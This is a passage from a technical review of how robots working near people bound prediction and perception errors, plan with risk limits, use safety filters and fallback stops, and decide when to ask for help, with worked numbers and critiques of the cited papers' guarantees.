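κ describes the strength of the feedback. It combines how much the robot's plan changes with the radius and how much the person's path changes with the plan. If the old radius is 2 metres, the data support 0.8 and κ is 0.5, the new radius is 1.2 metres. The extra 40 centimetres cover the largest change in behaviour that the step from 2 to 1.2 metres could cause. If the next data again support 0.8 metres, the radius falls to 0.93.

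They tested the rule on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, a reaction deliberately left out of the predictor. They aimed for 90% coverage. A single calibration gave a radius of about 0.54 metres, and coverage fell to almost zero. Coverage also fell close to zero in the early rounds when they recalibrated each round without the allowance. With the allowance, coverage stayed at the target while the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres. In a second test with simulated drones, every method avoided all collisions because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way. The drone test used κ = 0.6, although the proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below one third.

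For a robot at a workbench, the weak point is κ, because the proof assumes that a small change in the robot's plan causes only a proportionally small change in the person's path. But changing the plan by a few centimetres can change a person's decision, such as whether to cross in front of the robot or wait, and move the person by a metre. Cherenson and Panagou need a similar limit for their robot teams, but a builder can derive it from the robots' known controllers, and a worker has no such specification. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* instead simulates how people would respond to each candidate plan and calculates the sets from those simulations. Its guarantee depends on simulated people reacting as real ones do.

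Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove a general limit that depends on L, the largest change in the data per unit of change in the predictor. They measure the change in the data as the largest difference it makes to the probability of any event. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the target coverage in every environment with that L without sometimes giving a prediction that includes every possible outcome. Below 1, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires four times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as much. These are worst cases, so a particular workplace may be easier. The experiments include credit scoring but no robots, and the value of L for people working beside a robot arm is unknown.

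The amount of data needed is a problem even without this factor. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 1,000 simulated encounters per round for the car. If a worker passes a robot 50 times a day, one round takes 20 working days. Their correction for a finite sample also requires far more data at low miss rates. For a 99.99% target with 95% confidence, it would need about 150 million encounters per round, while the exact binomial calculation that Cherenson and Panagou use would need about 30,000. Even 30,000 encounters would take more than two years at 50 a day, for a single change of the margin.

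## Planning motion with those bounds

Once a robot has an error bound or a set of probabilities, it needs a rule for deciding which movements it may make. Builders mainly use three kinds.

| Rule | Constraint | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the space the person may occupy | The robot stays outside every position within a radius r of the forecast | An error radius that holds for the whole movement, or the person's top speed | There is room to spare, and the forecast probabilities are unreliable |
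| Cap the probability of collision | P(collision on the path) ≤ a limit, such as 1% | A probability for every place the person could be, accurate even for unlikely places | The robot has several routes and time to compare them |
| Add a margin to a safety filter | The clearance may shrink only at a limited rate, which falls as the clearance does | Current positions and velocities, with a bound on their errors | A planner's commands need a last check many times a second |

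The three rules react differently when a worker unexpectedly steps sideways. A radius of 11 centimetres calibrated on past data stays the same, although the centre of the region moves with the forecast. The probability cap reacts because the step lowers the robot's confidence in its model. The filter reacts to the worker's new velocity, whatever the reason for the step. A builder can combine them, for example by using the cap to choose a path and the filter to check each command along it.

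### What the sideways step does to a plan

The robot calculates the risk of a plan by averaging over its values of β:

P(collision) = Σ b(β) · P(collision | β)

Suppose a plan has a collision probability of 6% if β is 0.1, 2% if β is 1 and 0.1% if β is 5. The weights before and after the sideways step come from the earlier example.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 | Risk of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
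| Collision probability | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.001 | |
| Weight before the step | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| Weight after the step | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 3.4% |

With a limit of 1%, the robot accepts the plan before the step and rejects it afterwards. It must then find a wider path, slow down or wait.

Even before the step, the lowest β contributed 0.3 of the 0.49 percentage points, although its weight was only 5%. The result therefore depends heavily on the part of the forecast supported by the least data. If the worker now walks straight ahead and the collision probabilities for each β stay the same, the risk falls to 2.2% after one step, 1.2% after two and 0.7% after three. A robot that waits can use the plan again after the third step.

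### A worst case for the robot, probabilities for the person

The robot's motion is uncertain as well as the person's, because the robot doesn't follow its plan exactly. The quadcopter that Fisac and colleagues used planned its path with a simple model in which it could change velocity instantly. The real aircraft has to tilt first, and wind can push it off course.

They handled this with an existing method, FaSTrack. Before the flight, it calculates a controller and a box around the planned position. The controller keeps the quadcopter inside the box as long as disturbances stay within assumed limits. The planner needs only the size of the box, and it treats a collision with a person as possible if any point in the box would be too close to them.

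In their example, the quadcopter had to stay out of a square 30 centimetres wide centred on the person. If the box were 20 centimetres wide, the planner would add up the probability of the person being in a square 50 centimetres wide around the planned position. If the forecast is right, the true collision probability at that moment can't exceed this total. The larger square has 2.8 times the area, so a risk of 0.4% without the box could become 1.1% with it, and the planner would reject that position.

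Treating the two uncertainties differently makes sense, because an engineer can measure how far a quadcopter strays from its path but can't set a useful worst-case bound on what a person will do. The box doesn't cover errors in the robot's estimate of its own position.

### How far to trust the 1% limit

The limit is supposed to apply to the whole path. The exact probability of a collision on a path is

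P_path = 1 − Π P(no collision at time τ | no collision before τ)

where the product runs over all moments τ. Calculating it would mean considering every path the person might take, which Fisac and colleagues considered too slow for planning in real time. They used the largest risk at any single moment instead:

P_path ≈ max_τ P(collision at time τ)

A whole path is at least as risky as its worst moment, and it can be much riskier. Suppose a path has ten moments, each with a risk of 0.9%. The planner accepts it because the largest value is below 1%. But the whole path's risk could be anywhere from 0.9% to 9%, depending on how much the risks overlap.

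Fisac and colleagues argue that the collision risks at successive moments overlap a lot, since a person who is in the way at one moment will probably still be there at the next. That is reasonable when the robot crosses the person's path once, but not when it drives past three parts bins in turn and the worker might be at any one of them. The worker can't be at two bins on the same walk, so if each encounter has a risk of 0.9%, the total risk is 2.7%.

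They acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and defend it by saying that the robot constantly replans. As before, replanning helps only if the robot can still stop or turn in time. The defense also depends on what the robot will do later, and they don't calculate how much risk replanning removes. Their planner therefore doesn't guarantee a collision probability below 1% for the path it has chosen.

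A builder who wants a real upper limit on the risk of the whole path can add up the risks at each moment. To keep the total below 1% over ten moments, the risk per moment would have to average less than 0.1%. This limit gets stricter as the planner divides time more finely. A four-second path checked 25 times a second has 100 moments, so the average would have to stay below 0.01%.

Sampling avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues drew 8,192 complete paths for a person, and a planner could calculate the fraction that collide with the robot at any moment. If the risk is 1%, the random error in that fraction is about 0.1 percentage points. The fraction still estimates only the risk according to the human model.

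### Limiting how fast the clearance may shrink

A safety filter checks each command just before the robot carries it out. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 metre from a worker, so h is the distance minus 1 metre. The filter requires

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a constant that the builder chooses. The clearance may shrink, but more slowly the less of it is left.

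With α = 1 per second and a worker who stands still, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, 0.5 metres per second at 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres per second at 1.1 metres. If the worker walks towards the robot at 0.3 metres per second, the robot may approach at only 0.2 metres per second when they are 1.5 metres apart. If the worker approaches at 1.6 metres per second from 2 metres away, the robot must back away at 0.6 metres per second.

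The filter searches for the command that meets this condition and is closest to the planned one. If the planned speed is 0.4 metres per second at 1.5 metres from a stationary worker, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the planned speed is 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.5.

The robot must be physically able to follow this rule, which requires a robot approaching at 1 metre per second to slow down at α metres per second squared. With α = 2, the brakes in the earlier example could just manage this when new, but not when worn, when their limit was 1.2. A robot that can't change its speed instantly therefore needs a barrier function that accounts for its speed as well as its distance.

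The filter also has to allow for the time between commands. A robot that approaches at 1 metre per second for a tenth of a second loses 10 centimetres of clearance. By then its permitted speed has dropped to 0.9 metres per second, but it is still moving at 1. Gonzales and colleagues account for this by adding a small margin proportional to the time between commands.

### A filter with a margin learned from data

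The condition depends on how the person will move next, which the robot has to predict. Gonzales and colleagues calculate ḣ + αh from the predicted movement and require it to be at least λ instead of zero. The margin λ covers the difference between this value and the value for the person's actual movement. They set λ by conformal risk control, using data from simulated encounters.

A single λ for all situations would have to be large, so a small trained neural network chooses λ from the positions of the robot and the person, the distance between them, the predicted safety value and the time. The robot leaves more room when the network estimates that prediction errors will be large.

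In simulation, they compared two versions of their method with a standard filter that ignores prediction errors and with MPPI, a planner that samples many possible movements. In the head-on test, a person approached the robot and chose at random to pass on the left or the right. In the crowd test, the robot crossed five scenes with people whose movements came from a model trained on recordings of pedestrians.

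| Method | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: reached goal | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard filter | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Filter with fixed λ | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Filter with λ chosen by the network | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |
| MPPI | – | – | 34.4% | 77.6% |

The adjustable margin gave the best compromise. With the fixed margin, the robot avoided all collisions in the head-on test but seldom got past the person. In the crowd, the fixed margin led to more collisions than the adjustable one, perhaps because a robot that stands still among moving people is in their way.

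The head-on figures come from 100 runs, so 2 collisions are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 7%. The crowd figures come from 500 runs. With the adjustable margin, the robot broke the filter's constraint in 53.2% of cases in the crowd, usually without a collision.

The researchers aimed for a 99% probability of safety at each step, and they concede that the robot missed this target because the network's margins are imperfect. They also describe the experiments as corresponding to γ = 0.99, but their theorem guarantees safety with probability 1 − γ, which would be only 1%. A 99% guarantee needs γ = 0.01, and the theorem then requires an extra margin of at least 1 in their units, on top of λ. With that margin, a robot and a person both standing still would have to be 1.41 metres apart instead of 1.

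Even a true 99% guarantee would apply only to individual steps of a tenth of a second. Each encounter lasted up to 80 steps, so as many as 80% of encounters could include a violation without breaking the guarantee.

The people in the calibration runs moved according to the same model that the robot used to predict them, so λ allows for random variation but not for an unknown destination. The simulated robot takes steering and acceleration commands, but the paper's barrier function depends only on positions, so those commands don't appear in ḣ. The paper doesn't explain how the filter handles this.

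### When the robot is wrong about where it is

The filter needs the true distance but has only an estimate. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) account for the error by calculating the same condition at the estimated state and subtracting a margin proportional to ε, the largest possible error. In the example above, an error of up to 20 centimetres reduces the permitted speed at a measured distance of 1.5 metres from 0.5 to 0.3 metres per second.

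Part of this margin grows with the size of the command, because a position error can also make the robot's estimate of the person's direction wrong, and a fast movement in a slightly wrong direction uses up more clearance than a slow one. If a gripper passes a hand at a measured distance of 30 centimetres and the hand's position is off by 12 centimetres, the direction can be wrong by up to 24 degrees. At 2 metres, the same error changes the direction by only about 3 degrees.

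If ε is too large, the filter may find no command that meets the condition. Dean and colleagues calculate the largest error at which such a command always exists, which a builder can use as a specification for the camera system. They also mention a common workaround, a slack variable that lets the filter violate the condition, with a penalty, when it can't be met. The guarantee no longer holds when the filter uses the slack, so a robot near people should treat any use of it as a reason to switch to its fallback.

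They tested the method on a simulated Segway that estimated its tilt from camera images. The tilt left the safe range with the standard filter but stayed within it with the robust one. Each filter was run only once, and the error in the robust run reached 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues later used the approach on a real Segway with a stereo camera (*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, 2021).

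Large errors cause a different problem when the robot has to go around something. Suppose a pillar is straight ahead and the robot's position could be off by 30 centimetres to either side. From some of the possible positions it should steer left, and from others right. A filter that requires a single command to be safe from all of them may leave the robot stuck in front of the pillar.

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, propose a compromise in which the filter takes the worst case over all possible positions only for the part of the condition that doesn't depend on the command, and relies on the estimate for the steering direction. The robot can then check whether the chosen command is safe from every possible position. They also trained a neural network that replaces the worst-case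 calculation and runs faster, but it has no guarantee.

They simulated 1,000 quadcopter flights past an obstacle with each filter. These results are for the higher of the two noise levels they report.

| Filter | Collisions | Ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Margin at the estimate, adjusted to the error | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| One command safe from every possible position | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
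| Compromise | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Compromise, learned version | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The 45 milliseconds matter near people, because they would add almost 12 centimetres to the separation distance in the earlier example.

The researchers also tried the learned filter on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten trials with the standard filter and in none of ten with the learned one. If the filters were equally safe, all three collisions would still happen with the standard one by chance about 10% of the time. The obstacles didn't move, so the test gives little evidence of how safe the filter is around people.

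### Adding margins together

A robot may have separate margins for errors in its forecast, its camera and its estimate of its own position. Adding them is simplest, but this can count the same error twice.

For example, a builder might compare forecasts with positions from a motion-capture system and get an error radius of 11 centimetres. If the forecasts started from the robot's own camera data, that radius already includes the camera's error, and a separate camera margin is unnecessary. A separate margin is needed if the builder instead compared the forecasts with later positions from the same camera. If a knocked mount shifts all the camera's readings by 7 centimetres, the forecasts and the measured positions shift together, so the radius doesn't include that error.

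Some errors cancel because they shift two position estimates equally. If one camera locates both the gripper and the worker's hand, a 3-centimetre offset shifts both estimates and leaves the distance between them unchanged. Adding a separate 3-centimetre margin for each would keep them 6 centimetres farther apart than this error requires.

Separate worst cases may also be impossible at the same time, because the robot's worst position for one part of the filter's condition may differ from its worst position for another. Rober and colleagues prove that adding the separate worst cases is at least as strict as calculating the worst case jointly.

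Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller total than adding them. This method is wrong when the errors have a common cause. Suppose all the robot's position data are 60 milliseconds old. A worker approaching at 1.6 metres per second is then 9.6 centimetres closer than the robot calculates, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second is 6 centimetres further forward. The total error is 15.6 centimetres, but the square-root method gives 11.3.

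Adding the margins in full covers that case if each margin is large enough by itself. But a common cause can make several margins fail at once. Spilled coffee makes the worker take a detour that the human model doesn't predict, and also makes the robot's wheel slip. The two margins may then fail together far more often than their separate miss rates suggest, as can two sensors watching the same worker.

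The builder can avoid much of this by measuring the error in the final quantity, as Gonzales and colleagues do with the value their filter checks. One margin then covers every combination of errors that occurred in the recorded cases. The recordings have to include the combinations the robot may meet, though, and the simulated encounters in that study included no knocked cameras or slipping wheels.

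### When every path looks unsafe

Large margins can leave the robot without a safe path. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets a worker walking along the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide. The worker is 50 centimetres across, and the forecast has an error radius of 40 centimetres one second ahead and 80 centimetres two seconds ahead. This leaves 85 centimetres of free space on either side of the worker at one second, but only 45 at two seconds. If the two would meet in two seconds, the robot finds no safe path and stops, although people routinely pass each other in such corridors.

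This is the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes it partly to an "uncertainty explosion", in which cautious forecasts for several people together block every path. According to earlier work it cites, better forecasts alone would not solve the problem. If five people walk side by side with gaps of 50 centimetres, a robot 60 centimetres wide can know their paths perfectly and still find no way through, because its model doesn't account for the room they would make for it.

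**Modelling how people make room.** The robot can predict its own path and the person's together. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) multiplies the probability of each pair of paths by a factor for every moment:

1 − exp(−d²/(2γ))

Here d is the distance between robot and person, and γ sets how much room they give each other. With γ = 0.1 square metres, the factor is 0.99 at a distance of 1 metre and 0.18 at 20 centimetres. This makes pairs of paths that nearly collide improbable, so in the most probable pair the robot and the person both move aside a little. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) says such a link between prediction and planning is necessary to avoid freezing. It also interprets the spread of the forecast for a person as how much room that person will make.

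Treating a wide forecast as a sign that a worker will make room is risky at a workbench. A forecast can be wide because the worker is flexible or because the robot can't tell what the worker is doing. In the second case, the robot should keep away. A worker who faces the other way or carries a large carton won't step aside. Similarly, in driving simulations by Tian and colleagues, fully trusting a model in which each side adjusts to the other led to collisions with distracted drivers. The robot should therefore count on people making room only while its confidence in that model is high.

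Steering early can also help a robot avoid freezing. *Frozone* (2020) calculates the zone where the robot would probably freeze and steers around it, which led to less freezing than the methods it was compared with. According to the paper, the method can't prevent freezing altogether unless people cooperate.

**Moving to learn more.** In the corridor, the robot could move 20 centimetres to the right and see whether the worker moves the other way. At the bench, it could shift its camera to look behind the carton. *Safe Exploration* (2015) describes a controller that estimates its uncertainty about the person during the interaction. In simulation, the controller reproduced the way people act to reduce uncertainty when they interact with each other. Any movement made to learn more has to be safe under the current forecast, not the better forecast it might lead to. Sometimes the robot only needs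 to wait. In the earlier example, three straight steps by the worker brought the risk back below 1%.

**Accepting a stated risk.** Raising the limit from 1% to 4% would let the robot carry out its plan right after the sideways step. Fisac and colleagues leave this choice to the designers or operators. But the total risk also depends on how often the robot uses a path with that limit. If a robot passed a worker 60 times an hour and each pass actually had a 1% chance of a collision, it would hit the worker about every 100 minutes. Replanning and the filter should prevent most of these collisions, but the builder has to show how many.

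The builder can also state which collisions are acceptable. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, studied a robot that helps people to dress. It has to pull a sleeve over an arm, so a planner that forbids all contact would freeze. Their planner requires the robot either to stay outside the region where the arm could be or to keep the possible impact low. They measure the impact as

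(e + 1)‖v_R − v_H‖ / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

where v_R and v_H are the velocities of robot and person, m_R and m_H their masses, and e describes how strongly they rebound. Li and colleagues report that this made the robot significantly more efficient without making it less safe by their definition.

Their guarantee is stronger in one respect than the one Gonzales and colleagues aim for, because it covers the whole period of operation instead of a single step. But it assumes that the person's movements are smooth and deterministic, even during a collision, and that a stopped robot can't hurt anyone. The second assumption is doubtful because, in the formula, the impact depends on the difference between the person's and the robot's velocities. If the limit corresponds to 0.25 metres per second, a worker who swings a hand into a stationary gripper at 1 metre per second exceeds it fourfold.

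## Slowing, stopping, asking for help and telling people

When a check fails, the robot can stop, slow down, widen its margins, move away, ask a question or hand over control. The best response depends on which estimate failed, how much time is left and whether stopping is safe at that point, since an arm can stop with someone's hand trapped underneath it.

### Choosing a response

Suppose a worker and a robot are 2 metres apart and moving towards each other, the worker at 1.6 metres per second and the robot at 1 metre per second. They would meet in 0.77 seconds, and the robot in the earlier example needs 0.7 seconds to react and stop. A question takes several seconds to read and answer, so the robot can ask one only when it is standing still or has room to wait. Handing over control also takes time, and a worker with both hands inside a gearbox can't take over a robot arm.

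Each response relies on other estimates that still have to be right.

| Failed estimate | First response | What the response relies on |
|---|---|---|
| What the person will do | Widen the margins and slow down | The person's measured position and the robot's brakes |
| Where the person's body is | Slow down or stop, and treat unseen space as occupied | The last reliable position and a limit on how fast people move |
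| Where the robot is | Stop on the spot | The brakes |
| How well the robot brakes | Slow down at once and keep a longer distance | The latest braking measurement |
| What the person wants | Pause somewhere safe, then ask | Someone with time to answer |

Moving away can be risky. A robot that no longer knows where it is shouldn't drive back to its dock, because it can't tell what is in the way. An arm that can no longer detect a worker can retrace the path it just took, but a person can walk 80 centimetres into that path in half a second. Some camera-based systems keep using older predictions for a short time, which is safe only while those predictions still cover everywhere the person could be.

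### When stopping does harm

Suppose an arm lowers a part onto a bench and traps a worker's hand. If the hand resists like a spring with a stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre and the arm stops 5 millimetres after touching it, the arm keeps pressing with 150 newtons while it stands still. Cutting the power doesn't help if the brakes lock the joints, as they do on many arms. The arm has to back away from the bench or let the worker push it up.

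*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the peak force in the first half second of a contact from the lasting pressure that follows. Its method, SARA shield, limits only the peak force, by slowing the arm before it can touch anyone. The lasting pressure needs a separate reaction. In the paper's tests, a force sensor on the gripper triggered one within 100 milliseconds.

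An arm moving at 10 centimetres per second can travel a centimetre in 100 milliseconds, so it has to approach slowly even with a fast sensor. A robot that always stopped before contact couldn't hand anything over. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training collaborative robots, therefore includes a mode that slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second before contact, so that it moves only half a millimetre in 100 milliseconds.

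SARA shield saves time by slowing the arm this much only where it could trap someone. The arm can trap someone only if the person could be touching both the arm and a fixed surface, the gap between the two is narrower than the body part, and some point on the arm is moving towards the surface. For a sharp edge touching a hand, Thumm and colleagues allow 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 joules if it is free to move. With an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms at the point of contact, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.10 and 0.42 metres per second. Similar rules apply when the arm could trap a hand between two of its own links.

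A load held over a person is also dangerous because it could fall. A 5-kilogram part that falls 50 centimetres hits with about 25 joules, more than 200 times the 0.11 joules that SARA shield allows for contact with the face. SARA shield checks the energy of the moving arm, so a stationary arm holding a load above someone's head would pass this check.

The right response depends on what failed. If the grip is weakening, the arm should move the load to a clear side immediately. If the camera has failed, the arm can't detect which side is clear, so it should usually hold still and sound a warning so that the person steps away.

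The builder can avoid this choice by controlling when the arm starts. Suppose the arm takes 1.5 seconds to carry the load across an aisle, and people walk at no more than 1.6 metres per second. If the arm starts only when nobody is within 2.4 metres of the load's path, it can finish before anyone can walk underneath it. If the camera then fails halfway across, finishing the movement is safer than stopping.

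### Moving only when a stop is ready

After a failure, the robot may lack the data or the time to plan a safe stop. SARA shield therefore plans one before every step, which takes a few milliseconds:

1. The software plans one step towards the goal, followed by a complete stop along the same path.
2. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during the step and the stop, and all the space the person could reach in that time.
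3. If the two don't overlap, or if any contact would stay within the energy limits, the arm takes the step and the software stores the stop.
4. If the check fails, the arm carries out the stop it stored before the previous step.

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) describe an earlier version that allows no contact with a moving arm, and explain by induction why it stays safe. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. It takes a step only if it has a verified way to stop afterwards, and every stop returns it to rest, so it never moves without a verified stop available.

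The stored stop already allows for every place the person could reach before the arm is at rest, so it doesn't matter whether the next check fails because the person came closer or because the robot chose a bad movement. If stopping takes half a second and people move at up to 1.6 metres per second, the stop allows for 80 centimetres of movement in every direction.

The arm keeps checking new steps while it brakes, and it speeds up again as soon as one passes. At 250 checks a second, a single failed check causes 4 milliseconds of braking. If the arm brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it loses less than 1 centimetre per second of speed, so a false alarm barely slows it as long as the next check passes.

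Thumm and colleagues measured how much work the arm could still do by recording six people at five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and replaying their movements with a simulated arm. They compared how far the arm got along its path with how far it would have got without a safety system.

| Rule | Share of the path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 metres of the arm's base | 6.8% |
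| Never exceed 0.25 metres per second | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The recorded people worked beside an arm that stood still, so they had no reason to avoid it. The results were similar when a user worked beside a real moving arm, at 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. The researchers also pressed the arm against a certified force-measuring device and had it hit a pendulum, and no measurement exceeded the limits.

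The guarantee holds only if the person's measured position is within a known error of the true one, which the researchers ensured with a motion-tracking system. If a camera places a hidden wrist 12 centimetres from its true position and the assumed maximum error is 5 centimetres, the stored stop is based on the same wrong position as the failed check. Weak brakes also invalidate the stop, because the robot travels further than the software verified. The 2022 paper assumed that people move at up to 2 metres per second, and the 2024 paper assumed 1.6. A hand moving at 2 metres per second can get 20 centimetres beyond the space calculated for 1.6 in half a second. The 2024 paper also assumes that people don't hit the arm themselves.

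### Keeping a recovery within reach

Some robots, such as the drone over a busy road mentioned earlier, can't stop where they are. Once its camera has failed, the drone may no longer be able to find a better place to land. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this with model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

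Their planner needs a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can remain safe without the failed sensor. For the drone, this could be every state in which it is standing on the ground beside the road. The planner then calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan together, under these conditions:

R_k ⊆ X for k = 0, …, T

R_{T+1} ⊆ X_R

u₀ = u₀ᶠ

R_k contains every state the robot could be in after k steps of the fallback, allowing for wind and the usual errors in perception. X contains the permitted states and X_R is the recovery set. The last line requires both plans to begin with the same command, so that the robot can continue with either plan after carrying it out. If the alarm sounds, the robot follows the rest of the fallback, which uses only measurements that still work, such as its speed.

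A simulated drone had to cross a road 2 metres wide. It at first stayed able to land on the near side, then slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a path from which it could land on the far side. A drone that didn't plan a fallback until its vision had failed came down on the road. In another test, the drone's vision failed while it was landing, and its fallback was to climb away. A drone whose planner assumed that vision would always work crashed. The alarm was perfect in both tests, so the tests show only the value of the planning.

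**Calibrating the alarm.** The fallback works only if the alarm sounds by the time the perception error exceeds the limit used in planning. The researchers record complete runs in which they know the robot's true state. In each run, they find the first moment the error exceeds the limit and note an anomaly detector's score at that moment. They then use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold from these scores.

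Suppose 99 recorded runs contain a fault, and the builder sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores. By the same ranking argument as for error bounds, a new fault under the same conditions has a 5% chance of scoring too low to trigger the alarm. (The paper's own bound is slightly looser, at 6%.)

Only runs with a fault count towards the calibration, so guaranteeing a low miss rate again requires a lot of data. With too few such runs, the guarantee holds only if the alarm sounds constantly. The guarantee also holds with a poor anomaly detector, but there are more false alarms.

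The main test used a simulated aircraft that taxied along a runway and had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. The neural network that processed its camera images was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the test included rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm with 100 runs and tested it on 900. The rate of missed faults stayed below the calculated bound at every setting, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero even when the permitted risk was as low as 5%. With a permitted risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that stopped would otherwise have left it.

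The remaining stops, up to a fifth of the total, were unnecessary. Each one leaves the aircraft where it is until someone intervenes, because the method cannot resume normal operation after an alarm. SARA shield, by comparison, can resume a few milliseconds after stopping. The guarantee also weakens if conditions differ from those in the calibration runs. Even a 5% chance of missing a fault is too high near people if nothing else would detect it.

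For an arm that carries heavy parts, a recovery set could contain the positions where the load is above the bench or low over empty floor. The planner would then let the arm start moving a load across the aisle only if the arm could reach one of these positions without its camera.

### Asking which option is right

A robot that follows spoken or written instructions can be uncertain about what to do even when its sensors work perfectly. For example, it may be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when it sees one plastic bowl and one metal bowl. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help.

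A language model is given the instruction and a description of the scene, and generates four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The language model then scores each option. Conformal prediction uses 400 example scenarios with known answers to set a threshold, and the robot discards every option that scores below it. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

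For example, suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.75 and the metal bowl 0.10, the robot uses the plastic one without asking. If they score 0.48 and 0.40, it asks which bowl the person means. For a task with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest score the right option received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They set a target of 75% correct plans for sorting and 85% for the kitchen. They also tested a method that used the language model's scores without calibration, adjusted so that it planned correctly as often as KnowNo.

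| Task | Method | Planned correctly | Completed the task | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting | Uncalibrated scores | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen | Uncalibrated scores | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

Calibration reduced the number of questions, but the robot still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. In the kitchen, it met its planning target but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers choosing a step but not carrying it out.

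A robot with a less suitable language model asks for help more often. When GPT-3.5 replaced Google's PaLM 2 in the kitchen task, the system again planned correctly 87% of the time but needed help in 86% of cases. *LBAP* (2024), a successor to KnowNo, combines the language model's confidence with a check on whether each action is feasible, which should bring the confidence closer to the actual chance of success.

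KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the scene description is correct and that people answer accurately. If the camera misses the plastic bowl, the description contains only the metal one, and the robot may put it in the microwave without asking. A person in a hurry might also choose the wrong bowl. The robot should therefore leave out any option that its own safety rules forbid.

### Predicting whether the whole task will succeed

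A robot can sometimes avoid trouble by reporting beforehand that a task is probably beyond it. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, propose a framework for this called factorized machine self-confidence. It considers five factors:

- how good the outcome is likely to be
- how well the robot's planner solves this kind of problem
- whether its model and data are valid
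- whether its goal matches what the user wants
- how it performed in the past

They have worked out how to calculate only the first two, which they illustrate with a simulated delivery robot. The other three are harder and include whether the robot's model is right at all.

To assess the likely outcome, the robot runs repeated simulations, as in the cargo test described earlier, and compares the results with a minimum that the user sets. Suppose the minimum is zero, and a robot gains 100 points for reaching its goal, loses 100 for falling into a crater and loses 1 for every move. If 80 of 100 simulated runs end with 80 points and 20 end with −110, the successes contribute an average of 64 points per run and the failures −22. The successes outweigh the failures almost three to one, so the robot would report fairly high confidence. If a crater is missing from the map, it will also be missing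 from all 100 simulations.

Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, start from the robot's assumptions instead. The designers list what each of its algorithms takes for granted, such as that the camera image is undistorted or that the robot moves at the commanded speed. They write a small checking program for each assumption and others that measure progress. The robot then predicts the total cost of the task, such as the time it will take:

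predicted total = cost so far + η × planned remaining cost

The planner estimates how much longer the task will take as if every assumption held. The robot then multiplies this estimate by a correction factor, η, based on past cases in which the checks gave similar results. Suppose a robot has worked for 40 seconds, expects to need another 60 and has a limit of 120. It will finish in time if η is at most 1.33. If η was that low in 7 of the 10 most similar past cases, the robot predicts a 70% chance of success.

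The method could predict performance during the task for two simulated robots and a real arm arranging blocks, including when conditions changed partway through. Cao and colleagues later calibrated the arm's predictions, as described earlier. The method can't detect the failure of an assumption that nobody listed, and writing the checks takes time that the designers could spend improving the robot.

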